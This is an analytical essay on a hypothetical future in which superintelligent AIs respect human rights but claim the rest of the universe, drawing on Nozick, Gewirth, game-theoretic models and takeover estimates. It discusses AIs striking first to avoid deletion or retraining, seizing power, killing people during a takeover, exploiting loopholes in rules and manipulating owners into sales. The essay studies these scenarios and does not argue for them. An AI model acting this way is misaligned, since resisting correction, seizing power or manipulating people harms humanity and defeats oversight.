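# If Superintelligences Respect Human Rights but Take the Rest of the Universe

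## Humans keep Earth while other goals take the rest

The Earth-only outcome is a hypothetical future in which superintelligent AI systems respect the rights of every living person but use nearly everything else within reach for purposes that humans do not share. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task. People would keep their lives, their property and their planet, while the other planets, the stars and billions of galaxies would go to the superintelligences. How good or bad that would be depends on theories of rights and property, on what the far future is worth, and on cosmology, which determines how much there is to divide.

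The more familiar worry about superintelligence is extinction. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a philosophy paper on whether such systems could have bad goals, describes the danger that a system's goals will conflict with humanity's continued existence and humanity will lose. The Earth-only outcome removes that danger but leaves the bad goals in place. A forum post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, describes nearly the same future as a likely result of current AI development. In it, humanity survives and lives well on a small fraction of the resources, while AIs take almost all the rest. The AIs in the post spare humanity because they care about it slightly, while those in the Earth-only outcome do so because they accept a rule.

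### Four assumptions

The outcome follows from four assumptions:

- The superintelligences never violate the rights of existing persons, meaning the people alive when the superintelligences gain power.
- Their final goals are alien. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas most people want money as a means to other things. An alien goal is one that humans do not share and would not endorse on reflection.
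- Nobody yet owns what lies beyond Earth.
- The superintelligences get there first.

Each of these conditions is needed. If the superintelligences ignored rights, people would survive only as long as nobody had a better use for Earth. If they shared human goals, they would spend the galaxies on things people value, and any complaint would be about who was in control. If somebody already owned the galaxies, taking them would be theft, which respect for rights rules out. And if humans had settled other stars before the superintelligences set off, those stars would be human property too.

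The assumption about ownership is the most open to dispute, because theories of property disagree on whether humanity has a prior claim on the stars. It could also fail because other civilisations may exist. The forum post allows for this but holds that a nontrivial part of the reachable universe would still be free for a civilisation from Earth to take.

A small lead may be enough to reach other galaxies first. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to send a self-copying probe to every galaxy within reach. Machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work grows exponentially and finishes in about 31 years. Launching the probes then uses about six hours of the swarm's output, if they travel at 80% of the speed of light and carry fusion rockets to slow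 down on arrival. None of this equipment exists. The paper uses what it calls exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and a later civilisation could plausibly build. But if anything like this is feasible, whoever builds the first swarm can launch probes to every reachable galaxy within a generation, and those probes will arrive before any sent later at the same speed.

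### Intelligence and final goals

A system far cleverer than any human could still want something humans find pointless, according to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2012. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at attaining goals, whatever they are. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

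The opposing idea, moral convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent reasoners would reach the same moral conclusions on some or all questions. One argument for it, which Dung takes from Müller and Cannon, is that humans can reconsider whether their goals make sense. A superintelligence is better than humans at every kind of reasoning, so it should be able to do the same and see that paperclips are not worth using up the universe for. Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal does not provide a motive to change it. A paperclip maximiser would judge the change by its current goal, and giving up that goal would lead to fewer paperclips. It might reason about ethics better than any human without being motivated by its conclusions.

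Dung also finds some support for orthogonality in how engineers train current systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to score as highly as it can on a reward function its designers specify, and the method works for more or less any reward function. Some systems trained on video games learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, and became very good at it. Dung acknowledges that this evidence is limited, because nobody knows whether the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs can come from just any reward, or whether the pattern holds for systems trained in other ways.

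Orthogonality makes alien goals possible, but it also means that understanding rights would not by itself lead a superintelligence to respect them. The Earth-only outcome therefore requires superintelligences to all accept a ban on violating rights, for whatever reasons, while agreeing about little else. This is coherent only if accepting the ban is a different sort of thing from having a goal.

### Goals rank outcomes and constraints remove actions

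The distinction comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who drew it in the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a minimal state. The book opens by claiming that individuals have rights and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, these rights are negative. They forbid others from doing certain things to a person, such as killing or assaulting her, but do not oblige anybody to help her. They also exist before any state or contract, which makes them well suited to superintelligences, since these have signed no contract with humanity.

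Nozick held that such rights are side constraints. A side constraint limits how an agent may pursue its goals and is not itself a goal to maximise. Suppose a gunman is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop him is to kill an innocent bystander.

An agent whose goal is to minimize the number of killings kills the bystander, because one killing is fewer than five. An agent that accepts a side constraint against killing rules out that option before comparing outcomes. It may still shout a warning or call the police, but if nothing else works, the five die and it has not broken its rule. The lecture notes in Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* make the same point with a town sheriff who could execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that will kill ten.

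To put the same contrast in symbols, let A be the set of actions open to an agent, and let U(a) measure how well the outcome of action a serves the agent's goal. An agent without constraints takes the action in A with the highest U(a). For the agent that minimises killings, U is minus the number of killings, so killing the bystander scores −1 and holding back scores −5. A side constraint adds the set V of actions that would violate somebody's rights. The constrained agent first removes V from A and then takes the remaining action with the highest U(a). It never scores the actions in V, so the size of their gains makes no difference.

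Many people find this paradoxical. If killing is so bad, how can it be right to let five killings happen when one would prevent them? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the paradox to two ideas that Nozick rejected. One is that killing is wrong because of its bad results, and the other is that this badness can be added up across people. For Nozick, each person has only one life, and the bystander who is killed gets nothing in return for losing it. According to the encyclopedia, his argument has a gap, because even if gains to one person cannot make up for another's losses, it does not follow that imposing those losses is forbidden.

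Nozick left open whether the constraints still hold when breaking one would avert a "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from claiming that rights constrain "to some extent" to claiming that they constrain entirely. The Earth-only outcome assumes the strict version, in which the superintelligences never violate the rights of existing persons. An exception for very large stakes would be dangerous here, because a superintelligence deciding what to do with whole galaxies would constantly face such stakes.

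### A shared constraint leaves goals almost free

Suppose two superintelligences accept the same ban on violating human rights. One wants paperclips, and the other wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can. The ban rules out the same actions for both, including killing people and seizing their land. It doesn't rank the remaining actions, which include everything they could do with the Andromeda galaxy. So one fills Andromeda with paperclips and the other fills it with computers, and neither violates any human right.

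The ban does constrain a few goals. A superintelligence that wanted a particular living person to suffer could never act on that wish, and one with a special use for Earth could not take it. Such cases are rare among possible goals, since the people whose rights are in question live on one planet and most goals can be pursued without it.

This also separates the Earth-only outcome from futures in which AIs protect people as one of their goals. A superintelligence that aimed to minimise killings of humans would have reason to watch and restrain everybody on Earth, because humans do much of the killing. One that is only forbidden to kill has no such reason, and can leave people to run their own affairs even if some of them commit murder.

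*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a third kind of agent, AIs with a weak goal of human welfare that competes with everything else they want. A commenter under the post called this a fragile equilibrium, because humans would go extinct if the AIs valued humanity a little less compared with other uses of the same resources. Another comment describes a superintelligence that lets everybody die and restarts humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve humanity using fairly few resources, but it would kill every existing person, which a side constraint forbids no matter how many resources it would save.

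### What is at stake

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so even light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The distance that light can cover, measured by where galaxies are now, is the integral of c/a(t) from the present to the infinite future, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to today. As a(t) grows, each further year of travel adds less, and the total approaches a finite limit. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives this limit as about 16.6 billion light-years. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 16.5 billion in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), where he calls the region inside it the affectable universe.

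Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. The count falls to 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. Ord's count is about 20 billion, so the lower figure of about 4 billion is safer to use. Two differences explain most of the gap. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of space slows them, so the fastest travel about 13.3 billion light-years and cover roughly half the volume Ord counts. Armstrong and Sandberg also include only bright galaxies, which gives them a little under half as many galaxies per unit of volume as Ord.

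*Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008) puts the number of stars in a large galaxy at about 10¹¹, or a hundred billion, and Armstrong and Sandberg give 2.5 × 10¹¹ for the Milky Way. Four billion galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each would hold 4 × 10²⁰ stars. Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³, and *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Even the smallest of these totals is about 50 billion stars for each of the eight billion people now alive.

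The simplest measure of Earth's share is the sunlight it receives, about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The Sun shines evenly in all directions, so at Earth's distance d its light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², so it catches R²/(4d²) of the light. With R at 6,371 kilometres and d at 149.6 million kilometres, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying by the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which agrees with Ord's rounded figure of 2 × 10¹⁷. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, some ten thousand times less.

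Ord also estimates the starlight available at larger scales. Dividing each of his figures by the total shows how little the exact boundary of the human share would change:

| What humans keep | Power in starlight (watts) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The solar system | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 |

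If humans kept the whole Milky Way, with its hundreds of billions of stars, they would still have only a billionth of the total.

These are rough upper bounds. Ord assumes the standard cosmological model, in which a constant dark energy drives the expansion, and different physics would change the limits. A civilisation travelling at a steady 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, since volume grows with the cube of distance. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that collecting it may be impossible. But stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation that could use the rest of that mass as energy would have far more than the table shows.

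The table suggests that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, which is right for the planet itself, but it could lose far more by delaying its expansion. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. Earth's share is 5 × 10⁻³⁰, so a delay of less than a trillionth of a second would lose as much as giving up Earth for good. This comparison holds for an agent that values every galaxy equally; one that is content with a few galaxies would hardly notice either loss. If the agent does value every galaxy equally, a weak goal of human welfare would protect people poorly whenever respecting them slowed its expansion, even slightly. A side constraint would still protect them, because the agent never weighs the delay against the violation.

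People who ask only how the superintelligences treat existing persons can call dividing the universe this way a success, since nobody loses anything they had a right to. Others would say that it disempowers humanity, because people no longer decide the future of the universe they live in. It is an astronomical loss, whatever happens on Earth, on the view that the galaxies could have held an immense number of good lives.

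## Why superintelligences might agree on rights but not on goals

Superintelligences with different goals could still accept the same ban on violating rights if their reasons for accepting it do not depend on those goals. Logic might give them such a reason if any agent that acts on purpose contradicts itself by denying rights to others. Profit might give them one if trading with people is more profitable than robbing them. Many powerful AIs sharing a world might also need secure property and find it risky to make an exception for humans. These reasons protect different people, and each would be affected differently if humans became far weaker than AIs.

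### Reason alone

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth published an argument in 1978 that starts from an agent with no moral beliefs at all and ends with rights for everybody. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives its main steps, which in condensed form are:

1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose E.
2. E is therefore good, by my own standard.
3. I could not act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
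4. My freedom and well-being are therefore goods that I must have.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them, meaning a right that puts a duty on others, though perhaps nobody else has one.
6. Other agents who act on purpose have the same claim right.
7. Every such agent therefore has it.

Gewirth called the result the principle of generic consistency. Under it, an agent must respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect as well as its own.

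The argument does not use the purpose E after the second step, so a superintelligence that makes paperclips and one that computes digits of pi would reach the same conclusion about rights and keep their separate goals. The Earth-only outcome needs this combination. Kornai claims that the argument binds an agent whatever it is trying to maximise. He compares it to geometry, where no superintelligence, however clever, could square the circle with ruler and compass, because a theorem rules it out. Kornai proposes turning Gewirth's argument into a proof that a computer can check, which would limit AIs in the same way. He prefers a proof to any physical safeguard because he estimates that safety from an existential threat allows no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, while the best measurements in physics are accurate to about 12 digits.

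The theorem about circles limits what anybody can do, but a theorem about rights would limit only what an agent can do without contradicting itself. An agent that doesn't mind the contradiction could still violate rights.

The argument may also be invalid. Kornai quotes the philosopher Nielsen, who held that it had to be wrong somewhere and that the task was to find where. The most likely error is in step 5, because needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player who needs her queen will defend it, but she does not think her opponent does wrong by capturing it. A defender of Gewirth can reply that an agent who denies having the right must accept that others may take its freedom away, which conflicts with step 4, that it must have freedom. But the "must" in step 4 expresses the agent's own needs, while "may" concerns what other agents are free to do. A paperclip maximiser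 can consistently believe that it must keep its factories and that a rival has no duty to leave them alone.

Step 6 depends on the same point. Consistency requires an agent to admit that whatever its own need justifies, a similar need justifies for others. But if its need justifies only defending itself, it only has to admit that others are justified in defending themselves, which it can do while attacking them. It owes them something only if step 5 has already established a claim that binds everyone, whatever they want.

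Kornai raises practical problems that would remain even with a flawless proof. One is that the rights belong to agents who can act on purpose, so a superintelligence has to recognise humans as such agents. People who believe that a goldfish has a three-second memory see no need to respect its freedom, and a superintelligence might see humans in much the same way. Kornai suggests building the ability to recognise agents deep into AI systems, or proving that every agent ought to acquire that ability, but admits it is unclear how such a proof would go.

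The other problem is that contradicting itself does an agent very little harm. People often do things they know they shouldn't, and Kornai gives the example of eating a slice of cheesecake. He hopes that more rational AIs would restrain less rational ones. He also hopes for a theorem showing that any logic powerful enough to compete must include Gewirth's conclusion, which would give AIs that respect rights an advantage over those that don't. He describes these ideas as speculative. Even if the theorem were proved, an AI could use the stronger logic, derive the principle and still not act on it.

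If the argument worked, it would protect more than the Earth-only outcome assumes. Kornai reads it as little more than "first, do no harm" and does not expect AIs to work for humanity's benefit. But Gewirth's own rights include some duties of aid. A right to well-being suggests why, since a starving person lacks well-being whether someone took her food or failed to bring her any. Besides existing people, the argument would protect other AIs, later generations once they could act, and possibly some apes, since Kornai notes that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans make tools for later use.

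### Moral knowledge without moral motives

A superintelligence that found nothing wrong with Gewirth's argument might still have no motive to act on it, as Dung argues. Moral internalism, in its strong form, seems to imply otherwise, since it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Häggström has combined it with two other views, that there are objective moral truths and that we can know them. If all three are correct, a superintelligence would know what is right and would want to do it.

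In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung grants the strong version and argues that the conclusion still does not follow.

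His reason is that internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict how learning a lot of ethics will affect someone's mind. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that she isn't making moral judgements and is only copying how other people use the word "ought". By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could call killing wrong and still kill everybody to make paperclips, and internalists would conclude only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement.

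Railton offers a more empirical reason for hope. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign of this. If so, it might be hard to build a system with high general intelligence and no moral sensitivity. Dung replies that this argument also concerns abilities, not motives. The reply is convincing that a system could have the abilities without the motives, but weaker on whether this is likely, because training that produces one might also tend to produce the other.

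Reason alone is therefore not enough for agreement, but it could help. If developers trained AIs to care about acting consistently, those AIs would learn from a sound version of Gewirth's argument which rights to respect. Kornai says that, without his further theorem, formalising the argument amounts to studying how to design AIs that submit to ethical reasoning voluntarily. Superintelligences would then all agree only if every developer succeeded, and one sufficiently powerful AI that didn't care about consistency could ignore the others.

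### Trade as a way out of conflict

Humans and AIs could respect each other's rights for mutual advantage, without any moral motive. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and has good reason to if a replacement would serve the owner's goals better. An AI cannot reach its goals once it has been deleted, so it has a reason to strike first. It would have to strike at police and governments too, because they would side with the owner.

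Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack by humans means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An attack by AIs means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
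| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side leaves it alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary except for their order. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

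Salib and Goldstein consider purely negative rights for AIs, such as a right not to be deleted, too fragile a remedy. In their example, humans still exploit the AIs, but the law makes them leave the AIs 1,500 out of the 5,000. That is more than the 1,000 the AIs would get by fighting, so they obey. But if the total is 3,999, no division works. The AIs need at least 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. And if humans did leave them alone, the AIs would do better by attacking.

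Such rights also lack credibility, because the side that grants them gives up value to the other by keeping its word and gains nothing directly in return. In the Earth-only outcome, the superintelligences would be making the promise, and humans would have as much reason to doubt it as AIs have to doubt humans in the model.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side would gain by giving up something it values less than what it gets. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because a side that broke it by destroying the other would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

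This result depends on the players being patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade counts for a constant fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that value, no number of trades is enough. Even patient players can end up at war, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading, so war remains stable once both sides expect it.

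Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, randomly chosen Israelis who were given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the groups had broadly similar abilities, so this is weak evidence about relations between a superintelligence and the people it outclasses.

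The model mainly covers AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, for which a war would be risky. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to defeat humanity reliably might need nothing from people. They also argue against giving AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power could change the payoffs and end the peace. That restriction would come too late in a world that already has superintelligences.

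### Trading with an AI that could simply take

Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) considers the harder case of an AI that is far stronger than people and gives their welfare no weight. The AI wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. If humans can punish theft, and would rather do so than let the AI keep the zinc, the AI expects the punishment and buys. Thompson then considers an AI too strong to punish.

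If there are rival superintelligences nearby, people can move their production out of a thief's reach. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything once, s the smaller amount it gets in each later period after people have left, and T the moderate amount it could take every period without driving them away. With a discount factor δ, now the weight the AI gives to each period compared with the one before, taking the moderate amount is better when

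δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss in the next period, and the right side is the immediate gain from stealing everything. For example, if S is 10, s is 2 and T is 5, the AI does not steal as long as δ is at least 0.625.

The same condition applies when one superintelligence has no rivals and people cannot leave. The AI holds back because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Thompson compares this AI to an autocrat who taxes a country instead of looting it. He expects superintelligences to be patient, since a digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make powerful ones more predatory.

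In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI is patient enough, it pays people in advance to make zinc. Otherwise it ignores them. The worst outcome thus occurs only if all three conditions hold: humans cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

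These results are much better for human survival than for human rights. In the repeated games, an AI too strong to punish never buys anything, whether or not it has rivals, because it always gains more from regular theft than from trade. Thompson calls the autocrat's tax a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return. He extends the reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate people and treat their illnesses to the extent that this raised their output. People would survive, but they would not keep their property as they do in the Earth-only outcome. The advance payments in the last case do respect property, but that game gives the AI no option of forcing people to work.

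### When humans have nothing to sell

Both models assume that AIs want something from people, but superintelligences might do every job better. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less skilled than yourself can be worthwhile. In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour, losing $500 of work. Betty, an accountant, takes a full hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI that searches for prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines, because it would find fewer primes if it used its chips to control repair robots.

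This works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would do the repairs itself, since it would use less energy than the people it could hire. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. A superintelligence whose goal could use the output of every star would eventually be short of energy.

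People could still sell things they own, such as land, but this protects them only until they have sold them. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility of a system that would destroy resources AIs want if AIs took over, though a superintelligence might disarm it first. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but they would have to offer something it wanted, and he assumes it wants nothing they have.

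Agreement based on advantage is therefore not a side constraint, because the AI still weighs robbery against trade and can choose robbery once trade is worthless. Advantage might produce a real constraint indirectly. Thompson notes that rulers sometimes limit their own power so that their subjects will invest more, and that an AI might commit to a fixed tax or a cap on what it takes. If an AI made such a commitment while it still needed people, by changing itself so that it would never want to break it, the protection could continue after it stopped needing them. The AI would gain from making this change only if people could check that it was real.

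### Order among many AIs

In a world with many superintelligences, AIs would have a reason to respect people's property even if they didn't need human labour. Each AI owns things and wants to keep them, so each benefits from rules against theft. If the AIs took everything people own because people had become weak and unproductive, every AI would learn that it could lose its own property if it became weak. Today's strongest systems may be weak compared with their successors, so they have a reason to oppose that precedent. Most countries protect retired people's property for a similar reason. Younger people could vote to seize the savings of everyone over eighty, but they expect to be old themselves.

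The argument has three premises: that there are many AIs and none can defeat all the others, that each gains from secure property, and that taking human property would make AI property less secure. Critics usually object to the last one. Property depends on someone able and willing to enforce it, and AIs that enforce one another's claims need not enforce human ones. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands outside Europe between themselves. Each wanted the other to respect its share, and neither thought this required respecting the claims of the people who already lived there.

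The strength of this objection depends on whom the AIs can exclude from property rights. A rule that strips the weak of their property would threaten every AI that might one day be weak, but AIs can easily tell humans from AIs, so they could take property only from humans without threatening any AI. Excluding humans is harder if human and AI property belong to one legal system. If AIs got their wealth through contracts with people, as Salib and Goldstein propose, cancelling human titles would cast doubt on titles that AIs bought from humans. This would matter less as the AIs built up wealth that humans had never owned, above all in space.

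A superintelligence would give up so little by sparing Earth that even a small risk of unsettling the rules among AIs might outweigh the gain from taking the planet. But taking it could be worth the risk if people got in the way of something larger, or if the AIs were confident that all of them saw humans as an exception to those rules. And if a single superintelligence became stronger than all the others together, it would not need to reassure them.

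This kind of order would protect whatever people are recognised as owning, though an AI might still persuade them to sign it away. It would not require anyone to help people who own nothing.

| Route | Who is covered | Is aid owed? | Under extreme inequality of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason alone | Every agent a superintelligence recognises as acting on purpose, including later generations | Some on Gewirth's view; Kornai relies only on a ban on harm | Holds if the AI cares about consistency, and has no force otherwise |
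| Mutual advantage | People with something AIs want | No, beyond what people buy or what keeps them productive | Tends towards regular theft, and fails once people have nothing to offer |
| Order among many AIs | Owners whose titles the AIs recognise | No | Holds while AIs are rivals and cannot safely treat humans as an exception |

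## What a ban on violating rights protects and what it permits

A superintelligence that accepts the ban still wants as much matter and energy as it can get, so it gains from any gap in the ban's wording. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), which argues for building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, gives the example of an AI that must never kill but might instead make people so miserable that they kill themselves. How much people keep therefore depends on what counts as a violation, including in cases no human court has had to decide.

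### Blocked sunlight and waste heat

The swarm of solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would leave Earth in the dark if it surrounded the Sun completely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that this alone would kill everybody, because Earth would freeze even if the AI had no hostility toward humans and no use for their bodies. He says an indifferent AI would also burn the biosphere, since it could have both sources of energy. From memory, he puts the energy in a square metre of biosphere at about ten times what sunlight supplies to a square metre in a day.

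Soares has in mind an AI that doesn't care about people at all. If it accepts the ban, it has to work out whether freezing Earth by blocking sunlight violates anybody's rights. Blocking sunlight kills people in the same way that blocking a diver's air pipe kills the diver. Sunlight reaches Earth without any help from AIs, just as air was reaching the diver until somebody stopped it, and he kills her even if he never touches her and doesn't care whether she lives. This is a closer comparison than a man who cuts down his own tree and takes the shade from the garden next door. An AI might prefer the tree comparison and say that it had only ended a benefit people happened to enjoy, since it touches nobody and enters nobody's land, and the Sun has no owner.

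The AI could also surround the Sun and light Earth with lamps. Nobody would freeze, but the AI would be supplying the light, and it might one day switch off the lamps and describe this as the end of a gift. That would be wrong too, since people would need the lamps only because of what the AI had done.

A ban that covers only intended harm leaves a wider gap. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) discusses an absolute version of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harming innocent people intentionally but may permit harm that an agent foresees and does not intend. Defenders of the doctrine use it to explain why a pilot may bomb a military target knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not aim at the civilians. An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would freeze Earth as a side effect, so the ban might allow this if the purpose were important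 enough. To protect people, the ban has to cover foreseen killing too, but that makes it much more restrictive, because almost every large project foreseeably carries some risk to somebody.

Heat is harder to classify than darkness because it comes in degrees. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Humanity's energy use, including what power stations and engines waste, is about 20 trillion watts, less than 0.02% of that. A planet's temperature in kelvin rises with the fourth root of the power it has to radiate away. If AIs on Earth released a hundred times as much heat as people do now, they would warm it by about 1.1 degrees, and if they released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, by nearly 50 degrees. Feedbacks such as melting ice would change both figures. If any warming counts as a rights violation, the ban outlaws every factory, including those that people own, but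 if only lethal warming counts, AIs are allowed to make the planet very unpleasant. Somebody would have to choose a limit, and rights against assault or theft don't determine what it should be.

### The price of sparing Earth

If the AI left a gap in the swarm for Earth's light, it would lose less than a billionth of the Sun's output. It would lose more by slowing its industry to keep the planet livable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guesses in a reply to Soares's post that this would delay expansion by something like a month rather than a year. He estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everybody. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, with a loss well below a billionth of the resources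 AIs could eventually use.

Ord estimates that roughly three galaxies are lost each year, so a month's delay would lose about a quarter of a galaxy. That is perhaps 25 billion stars, but only about one part in 60 billion of the total. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would accept that loss even if human welfare had a weight of only a billionth among its goals.

Greenblatt concludes that an AI's extremely weak wish to keep people alive would usually be enough to protect them from industrial expansion. He adds that this protection could fail if the AI were impatient, never got around to such a tiny priority, or were racing other AIs. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that moves a few days faster than its rivals can win a much larger share, even though the AIs as a group gain almost nothing. A ban that every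 superintelligence accepts would remove this danger, since they would all wait the same month and none would fall behind by sparing Earth. If some did not accept it, those that did would fall behind.

The ban also protects people more than an AI's slight concern for them would. Greenblatt notes that keeping people alive in a shelter takes fewer resources than preserving Earth, and that scanning their brains and running them as software takes fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of all resources. An AI that cared about people only slightly might boil the oceans and put everybody in a shelter. The ban forbids this because the AI would have to force people out of their homes.

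The ban would also forbid killing during a takeover, which Greenblatt thinks a weak wish to spare people would do little to prevent. In notes he describes as low-effort, he guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of all people would die and the chance of extinction would be about one in four.

Soares also expects an indifferent AI to kill people because humans who have built one superintelligence could build a second. An AI that may not kill must accept this risk. A strict ban also forbids it to seize a person's chips as a precaution, since building a computer on her own land violates nobody's rights until the machine attacks someone. The AI may still buy up chips, defend itself if attacked, and keep watch. One commenter under Soares's post points out that several superintelligent police officers per person would use little energy compared with human bodies. If the ban covers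 only bodies and property, it probably permits this surveillance as long as the AI watches from outside.

### Consent to a cleverer buyer

AIs could also acquire Earth by buying it. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes power that AIs gain through trade with humans, if the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. Under Nozick's theory of property, if people own their land justly and sell it voluntarily, the new distribution is just, however unequal it is. If AIs each year bought 2% of the land people still owned, people would own 36% of today's holdings after fifty years and 13% after a century.

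People who refused to sell would keep their plots, but they might lose their neighbours and the farms that had fed them, because the ban protects what each person owns and gives nobody a right to a functioning town. Most of Earth's surface is ocean, and no person or state owns most of that ocean. So whether humans "keep Earth" depends partly on the same theories of ownership that decide claims to other stars.

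Force and fraud invalidate a sale in ordinary law and on Nozick's view, but desperation does not always do so. Suppose a dying woman gives an AI her farm in return for a cure. According to Nozick, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. The woman's illness limits her options, and the AI has a right to withhold the cure, so on his view the sale is valid. An AI that could cure every disease could buy a great deal of land this way.

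Persuasion is harder to judge, because an AI might talk somebody into a terrible bargain without threats or lies. A ban on false statements would not stop an AI that knows a thousand relevant facts about a farm from mentioning only the forty that favour selling. Making it disclose all thousand would not help the owner decide.

A better test is whether the AI's method would have worked even if the sale had been bad for the owner. If the AI could have obtained her signature on any terms, the signature is evidence of the AI's skill but not of her having a reason to sell. Ordinary salesmanship often passes this test, since people regularly turn down bad offers, but hypnosis fails it. A superintelligence that understood a person well enough might fail it whenever it argued with her at all. The test would therefore invalidate many sales that AIs negotiated, but AIs could still buy land by posting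 a price and leaving the owner to think about it.

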